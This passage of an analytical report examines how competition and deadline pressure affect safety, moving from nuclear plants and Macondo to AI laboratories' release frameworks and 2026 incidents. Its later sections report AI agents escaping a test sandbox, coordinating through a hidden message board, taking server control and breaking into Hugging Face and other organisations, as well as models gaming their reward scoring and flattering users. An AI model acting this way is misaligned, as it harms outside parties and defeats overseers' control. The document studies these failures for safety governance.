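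Of the three studies, Hausman's comes closest to testing whether exposure to a market makes a hazardous organisation less safe, and it found no sign of this. However, the NRC kept its inspectors at every plant, so the study tested competition under strong regulation. The buyers were often companies that ran many reactors, and their experience may have offset some harm from competition. The measures are also only indirect signs of the risk of a disaster. Even a record without a disaster would prove little, since the shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger was lost. Fifty reactors running for ten years without a meltdown would rule out only a risk above about one in 170 per reactor per year, which is far higher than a safe plant's should be.

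#### Firms that just meet their forecasts

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined investor pressure on managers to meet stock market analysts' earnings forecasts. They matched American workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with employers' earnings. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher at firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably.

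Firms that narrowly met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them. General financial trouble cannot easily explain this, because it should have caused the most injuries at the firms that missed. The firms that narrowly met their forecasts also had heavier workloads and had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The link was weaker where unions were stronger, perhaps because workers there could more easily refuse. However, most of these injuries were ordinary, such as strains and cuts, and a firm can cause more of them by making people work faster without making an explosion more likely.

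#### How pressure might reach the procedures

None of these economists observed whether workers followed written procedures. A simulation by Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, suggests what to look for. In their model, safe behaviour depends on how closely people follow the rules and how good the rules are. Pressure to produce can damage either, because workers skip steps to save time and the organisation loses the time it needs to learn from incidents and improve the rules.

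A manager who responds to an accident by enforcing existing rules more strictly deals only with the skipped steps. Lyneis and Madnick argue that commitment to safety also means allowing enough time for safety tasks. Both kinds of damage fit what happened at Macondo, where Transocean had not changed a battery that its own policy required it to replace every year, and BP's engineers were still rewriting the plan for closing the well on the last day. But the assumptions in Lyneis and Madnick's model came largely from studies of safety attitudes and behaviour, not of major accidents.

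### How competition can make work safer

A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day. If poor maintenance forces it to shut down, a competing owner loses that income, whereas a regulated utility might have passed much of the loss on to its customers. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose by about 10 per cent at the reactors that were sold, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages. Many of the faults that stop a reactor are also safety problems, so preventing them can protect both income and safety.

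A day's delay at Macondo cost BP about the same amount, but there it discouraged care. The rig earned BP nothing until the well was finished, so even a successful check added cost without bringing in revenue. The cost of a lost day encourages care only when skipping a check is likely to cause a longer delay soon.

Even at a reactor, the financial incentive can work against safety once managers suspect a fault, because looking for it may mean shutting down. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the owner put off the inspection for several weeks, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

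Reputation can also discipline a company if customers can tell who was at fault and go elsewhere. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes for which the airline was to blame, but not after other crashes. Passengers can choose another airline, but people buying petrol can't easily avoid the company responsible for an accident at a well, because they usually don't know which well their petrol came from.

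Liability should have a similar effect. At Macondo, BP's manager put the cost of the cement survey at a little over $500,000. If a blowout would cost the company $50 billion, the survey was worth buying as long as it reduced the chance of one by more than about one in 100,000. BP's staff knew the cement job was risky, so a company that cared only about profit should have paid for the survey. Greed alone therefore doesn't explain the decision to skip the survey very well. Either the team badly underestimated the risk, or the people who made the decision were judged on schedule and spending and would never pay the $50 billion themselves.

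Liability is a weaker deterrent for a small firm. A contractor with assets of $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can lose only the $10 million, so it has little financial reason to guard against the rest. This might partly explain why Rose found the link between profits and accidents mainly among smaller airlines, though her data can't establish that.

### A deadline is different from a market

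A firm in a lasting market expects to sell to the same customers next year, so an accident today would cost it future business. A fixed deadline, or a race that rewards only the first to finish, can weaken this incentive to avoid accidents.

If delay costs a company a steady $1 million a day, a half-day safety test always costs $500,000, and the company can budget for it. If delay instead costs nothing until a fixed date, when a lease worth $100 million expires, the same test costs almost nothing a week before the deadline but might cost $100 million when only hours remain. Pressure is greatest on the final checks, because they are closest to the deadline and earlier delays have used up the time set aside for them.

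Competitors in a race also cannot see how careful the others are being. Each may skip a test for fear that the others have, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Boeing was partly in this position when it hurried to compete with Airbus, although both companies expected to go on selling aircraft for decades. AI developers may be in the same position when they choose a model's release date.

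Caskey and Ozel's results fit this distinction fairly well. An earnings forecast sets a target and a date, and injuries were most common at firms that barely met the target. Hausman studied lasting competition and found no harm. But the two studies differ in industry, regulation and type of accident, so the contrast is only suggestive. Macondo was under both kinds of pressure. On 20 April the lease deadline was still 26 days away, with another job to finish first, so people were probably thinking more about the daily cost than the date.

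### Where pressure most plausibly does harm

Pressure is most likely to cause harm when skipping a safeguard saves time now and the accident it would prevent is rare or years away. The danger is greater if the person who decides will have to answer for the delay but won't suffer the consequences of an accident, or if the firm is close to a deadline or target, or has too little money to cover the damage it could do. Regulators who can shut down a plant and workers who can refuse a job reduce the danger. A monopoly or government agency can meet most of these conditions even without rivals, as NASA's launch schedule and the cost-cutting around the Nimrod suggest.

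Researchers could test much of this with drilling records. Some leases expire on fixed dates, so a study could compare wells that crews finished in the month before such a deadline with wells the same rigs drilled when no deadline was near. It would count skipped checks, late changes of plan and kicks, which are unwanted inflows of fluid that can precede a blowout but happen much more often. If operators skipped an optional cement survey on 30 per cent of ordinary wells and 45 per cent of wells near a deadline, about 160 wells in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

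The researchers would have to allow for the difficulty of each well, which causes both delays and danger. One way is to classify each well by its geology before drilling starts. Another is to use delays unrelated to the well, such as those caused by a hurricane or a rig arriving late from its previous job. If wells delayed in these ways had more skipped checks and more kicks, time pressure would be the most likely cause. If they had more kicks but not more skipped checks, tiredness or haste would be a better explanation than weakened procedures.

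To test whether organisations without rivals do better, researchers would need more sales like those Hausman studied, preferably along with some changes in the other direction, where a government takes over a competing plant. They would need the same inspection and near-miss records from before and after each change of owner. They would also need to separate plants whose managers changed from plants that kept the same managers.

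## Release deadlines at AI laboratories

Release deadlines at AI laboratories put more pressure on safety tests than on other final checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, but not the minutes of their release decisions. Outsiders therefore learn how these decisions are made in practice mainly from what companies say after something has gone wrong and from staff who talk to reporters.

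### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines a High and a Critical threshold. It promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

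OpenAI's staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. The company's top leadership can accept or reject this advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group can therefore escalate concerns through a recognised route but cannot stop a release itself.

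METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, found conditions for halting a release in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision together and informed the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its thresholds, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before release.

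OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision, and the company went further when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

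The argument for letting a company release a dangerous model once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one is that waiting would achieve little. But the second model may be cheaper or more capable than the first, and the company that wants to release it also judges how much risk it adds. If several developers have the same exception, one careless release can loosen all their rules at once.

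OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, mainly to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the company's older framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not release the model without more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold, which is close to deciding in advance which result would make the company stop.

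When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it said the older one remains the foundation of its approach. In both, the decision depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI describes finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on test results, input from outside experts and the quality of the tests. Hale and colleagues would call this a process rule, and a tight deadline can easily weaken it.

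### How OpenAI's rules have changed

The first version of OpenAI's framework, written in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk with safeguards in place, and the board could veto a decision, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members for one-year terms and could override them. The 2025 version has a similar line of command, but leaders now judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently instead of relying on a score. Scoring a model under the old system required much the same judgement, but an outsider could compare the score with the decision.

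According to a Financial Times report summarised in Russian in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), OpenAI dissolved Preparedness, its team for assessing the most serious risks, in late July 2026 and gave the team's work on biological and cyber risks to other teams. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The reorganisation could fragment command, because no single unit now concentrates on the worst scenarios. However, the leadership still formally decides for the whole model, and testers who work alongside the engineers may learn more about the engineers' work.

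The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI described its new practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas in 2025 it described the group's review as a regular step before release. The newer wording may just be loose drafting, but it leaves unclear which decisions go to the group.

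The same post lists safety cases among the company's new processes. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If staff write these cases too late to change the model or the release date, they may produce the "apologetic" kind that Kelly warned about.

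### Two early cases

The first reported case of a skipped approval involved both OpenAI and Microsoft, whose joint safety board was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a second-hand claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small trial had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand. OpenAI's statement for the article defended the company's safety record in general terms.

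Microsoft has therefore confirmed the central fact, although the first report of it was second-hand. The case is a fairly clear example of fragmented command. The board had authority over the release, but Microsoft ran the search engine and could start a trial without the board.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is less well documented. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The report relies on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took one week, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

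According to The Decoder, a representative of the Preparedness team confirmed part of this, saying that the team had completed the tests but in a compressed period. Testers may find fewer flaws in a week than in a longer period, even if they complete the same tests. If a tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on any working day, the chance of finding it is about 23 per cent over five days and about 64 per cent over 20 days. A report could list the tests as complete in either case.

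The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can cancel a party, but it does suggest that leaders expected the model to pass. The case shows none of the three features (fragmented command, informal authority and reliance on memory), since the people who set the date were authorised to do so. It is better evidence that a deadline can weaken a check that written procedures still require.

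### Four cases from 2025

#### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the next week, automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and managers decided to go ahead because of the favourable results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

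People often enjoy flattery at the time, so a trial that counts immediate approval will favour a flattering model. The testers were better placed to notice the problem, but they could not quantify it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests fragmented command, informal authority or lost organisational memory. If anything, experienced people had too little influence. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and other figures looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial stage in which users could comment before launch.

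#### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, works from written instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025 users found that these included an order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking. On 14 May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said somebody had got around its code review and made an unauthorised change.

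xAI then published Grok's instructions, promised extra checks so that employees could not change them without review, and said it would set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Users saw the answers for themselves, but the explanation of how they came about rests on xAI's word. Informal authority might have been involved if colleagues let the change through because of who made it. xAI did not name the person in May, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person had unusual standing or merely the necessary password.

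In July Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. This time xAI blamed a code update and did not call it unauthorised. A review can stop people from making changes secretly, but it can stop a harmful update only if a reviewer can foresee what the update will do.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing document

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and had not published a card because the release was experimental. But within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller technical report in June, which included the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

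The public, undisputed dates show that the document was late, but they do not prove that the tests were late. The disagreement was about what counts as a release. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can postpone the paperwork without breaking its own rule as it interprets it. None of the three features is visible here.

#### Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4

Meta's case concerned a benchmark and had little to do with safety. LMArena, a public leaderboard, asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and ranks models by their votes. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had come second. A note in the announcement disclosed that the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for public download, which ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

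Meta said it experimented with many custom versions, and denied training its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference between its custom and released versions clearer. LMArena then tightened its rules, while Meta mainly responded by pointing developers to the released version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

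The rankings and Meta's note are on record, and LeCun spoke under his own name. Again none of the three features is evident, but competition probably mattered, since a leaderboard exists only to compare rivals. Although a misleading rank is not dangerous in itself, the same practice would be a safety problem if a company evaluated one version of a model for dangerous capabilities and released a different one.

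### Warnings about test monitoring

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The full report appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

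Reporters saw messages containing the warnings, but the article is less clear about whether they also saw the executives' answer in writing. The claim that OpenAI took no extra security measures comes from anonymous employees. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not deny the exchange.

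If the account is accurate, executives gave the schedule as their reason for not acting. Investigators at Macondo seldom had such direct evidence and mostly had to infer motives from what a decision saved. The executives' reason does not settle whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed records of the attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built that system, so the replay probably makes it look more effective than it would have been, but the employees' concern does seem to have been justified.

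Employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday decisions about security. Stuckey's post gives him that responsibility. It is less clear whether Brockman's does too, or whether people deferred to him because he was a founder, which would be an example of informal authority.

A smaller episode in the same report better illustrates informal practice. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, found a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. He submitted it to OpenAI's official flaw-reporting programme, where it stalled. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. OpenAI then fixed it. Personal contacts made up for the failing procedure, but a researcher without them would have had to keep waiting.

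Reporters are more likely to hear about warnings that executives ignored than about those they acted on. If staff sent executives 50 warnings in a year and 45 led to changes, the other five could still provide enough examples for a report like this one. OpenAI could let outsiders compare the two groups by publishing how many warnings it receives, how many lead to changes and how long people wait for an answer.

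### Work that OpenAI stopped

In other cases OpenAI accepted delay. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Nearly two weeks later, many of the paused jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

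OpenAI said that the new requirements had caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, as saying that however long it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed". A rule that halts work until its requirements are met gives staff some protection, since an engineer who is behind schedule cannot easily talk a colleague into an exception.

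It is harder to judge how well the pause matched the written rule. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it sometimes treated a model as past a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, but some training and testing continued.

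OpenAI could answer that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical and that the work it allowed already met the stricter requirements, and it may well be right. But the company was writing the standard while an important product depended on it, and a standard written under those conditions needs outside scrutiny. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before release.

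OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September the company designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The pause had therefore delayed the work but not prevented the release.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to the DT Next copy of the New York Times report. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them reached the internet. That halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time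 to meet its safety standards, so it may still release the model.

OpenAI has confirmed that it held the model back. By its account, escalation worked, because researchers objected and the release did not happen. It is less clear who made the decision or whether the researchers had to win an argument first. Neither this case nor the Astra pause shows any of the three features.

Both decisions count against the idea that a laboratory facing close competition will always put its schedule first. But they came after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians were watching and a second serious incident might have harmed OpenAI more than a delay would. The theory of drift predicts this kind of caution after a scare, and it is too early to know whether the caution will last.

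### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ.

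*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to a public letter from three dismissed safety team members with a statement and an internal memo. OpenAI denied the allegation and said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement said that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and that he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

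The dismissals are not in doubt, and both sides made their claims publicly, but the evidence about what the three did is not public. OpenAI needs rules about confidential information. It had also promised in September to give outside evaluators more access, and employees cannot work with evaluators without sharing some information. Unless the company has written down what they may share, an employee and his manager might disagree about whether he is cooperating or leaking.

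The former employees also say that their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had sound reasons, because colleagues cannot check them. The remaining staff have seen three people with safety concerns lose their jobs and have heard two explanations for it. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, sailors can see that nobody punishes a shipmate for a false alarm.

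The dismissals could also reveal some reliance on memory, because investigators learn things that never reach the final report, such as which leads they dropped and why. OpenAI had let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Much of the evidence therefore survives without the two investigators who left, but anything they had not written down would be harder to recover.

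## AI training and benchmark runs in 2026: who noticed, who decided, who could stop them

Safety frameworks mostly govern releases, but AI laboratories also run many training jobs and evaluations that customers never see. During several evaluations in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of these incidents. The companies admit much that outsiders could not have found out, but they describe what the agents did in much more detail than which staff made which decisions.

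### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a routine run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Much of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it.

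Each agent was supposed to work on its own, but agents had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server. Staff came across different parts of the problem over about eight weeks:

| Date | What people at OpenAI found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
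| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | They took the server offline and revoked the agents' access |
| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
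| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face, confirmed the link and blocked the benchmark |

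OpenAI does not say whom, if anyone, the team told in May, and it gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like an attack, so responders who trace suspicious activity to the test may think that explains it. But a real escape would also come from the test. Agents had taken control of the server the day before the advice, and they kept it for more than a week.

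The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision on 27 June, but OpenAI does not identify that person. It is also unclear who approved the restart on 7 July. By then, at least two groups of staff had seen agents using the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication.

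Those leaders' ignorance probably affected the restart. If they knew only about the compromised server, the problem would have looked like a software flaw that engineers had now blocked. Knowing what colleagues had seen in May and June would have given them reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out. The agents found one within about a day. The night shift on Piper Alpha similarly tried to restart a pump without knowing what was written on a colleague's permit.

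Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because agents in later runs carried it out through a different flaw. Stopping it would have helped only if OpenAI had also paused similar tests until it understood why the agents were communicating. Acting on the May observation might have achieved more, because OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Closing off both in May might have changed how the model behaved in July.

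OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended. The alert of 19 July, six days later, was about agents tampering with OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the agents to the attack when Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials they had found. Without Hugging Face's own investigation, they would have taken longer to find the link.

Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but a complete stop took much longer. People with the authority to stop runs can use it only on copies that somebody has kept track of. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job that used that family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also halted all training of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July.

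### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's plan for preventing another such incident includes rules for its staff as well as technical defences. The company is adding most of these rules to an existing response plan for AI safety incidents, so it already had a written procedure of some kind. The main additions are:

- **Escalation triggers.** OpenAI will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, graded by severity. Examples include trying to get past a boundary and coordinating with agents in other runs without permission.
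- **Named owners.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response.
- **Decision rights.** It will settle who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.
- **A 30-minute limit.** The most serious alerts will page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

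The new rules are indirect evidence about the old ones. If unauthorised coordination between agents had been a trigger in May, the team that saw it would have had to tell someone. If the plan had clearly assigned the right to approve a restart, OpenAI could presumably have said who used it on 7 July. But OpenAI says it will "clarify" decision rights and identify the teams "with more specificity", which suggests the old rules were vague rather than absent. The new rules may also record what staff already did.

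On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute limit, a run with a serious alert stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, by contrast, had to prove that it was unsafe.

This will interrupt some harmless runs, but it can still be the right policy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pause costs $1 million in idle computers and staff time, and an escape costs $100 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 per cent. Staff who ask only whether a run is probably harmless may let it continue at 5 per cent, so that is the wrong test for a rare and expensive accident.

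However, the responders of 27 June might have called the alert a false alarm because they had traced it to a hacking test, in which case the 30-minute limit would have changed nothing. The limit will work only if the triggers make clear that an alert is real whenever an agent crosses a boundary, even during a hacking test.

Staff also need to believe that they can use their power to stop a run, as sailors on an aircraft carrier do. OpenAI is letting paged responders end an experiment, and it is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. The automatic system may be more dependable, since a responder might hesitate to delay a colleague's project.

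### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, study the attack for six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

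Their report also shows how much the test differed from what OpenAI believed it was running. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a server that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was not designed to keep its users apart. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, though neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creators had meant them to be.

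OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Reviewing the tasks beforehand might therefore have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat, though an unsolved task is not always impossible, and it can be hard to prove that one is.

The researchers could not investigate the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its account of who knew what.

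The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first after they questioned how it had assembled the records, and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removal. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who depends on invitations will face the same pressure.

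A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and called for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if necessary. The comparison is fair on one point, because the board's investigators do not need an airline's permission to ask who approved a flight. METR itself has since urged fuller inquiries into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether a developer's planned remedies address them.

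### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's first problem in 2026 was in training. In February it discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, after staff saw signs that the model was learning to fool its scoring system. A faulty training environment can teach a model to cheat, for example by giving it full marks for disabling a program's tests instead of repairing the program.

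Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments and a person judged each one, but faults appeared faster than staff could remove them. Reviewers also dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

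Even careful reviewers can make this mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitors flag 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of the flags are false, so reviewers come to expect false alarms. If they dismiss one valid flag in five, 18 faulty environments stay in use, along with the 10 the monitors missed. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

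In a second fault, some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems from "messy code accumulating over time". This resembles drift, since nobody seems to have decided to lower the standard.

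In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required environments to meet a common specification. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. Every repaired environment needed new certification before it could enter another training run.

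To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, this model was willing to attack systems outside its test, while the publicly available models that Anthropic tried did not misbehave to the same degree. The vetting therefore guards against a real hazard, though the simulation results may not carry over fully to real systems.

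The freeze is better evidence of caution under competition than OpenAI's pauses in August, because it came before any public scandal and was a formal rule that applied to everyone. But Anthropic described it publicly only on 31 August, a month after disclosing serious incidents of its own. Anthropic does not say who ordered the freeze or how many environments it covered, and a freeze on changes is not the same as a halt to training.

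### The connection that nobody had checked

The second problem arose in hacking exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's AI model Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The exercises took place in Irregular's environments, which were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

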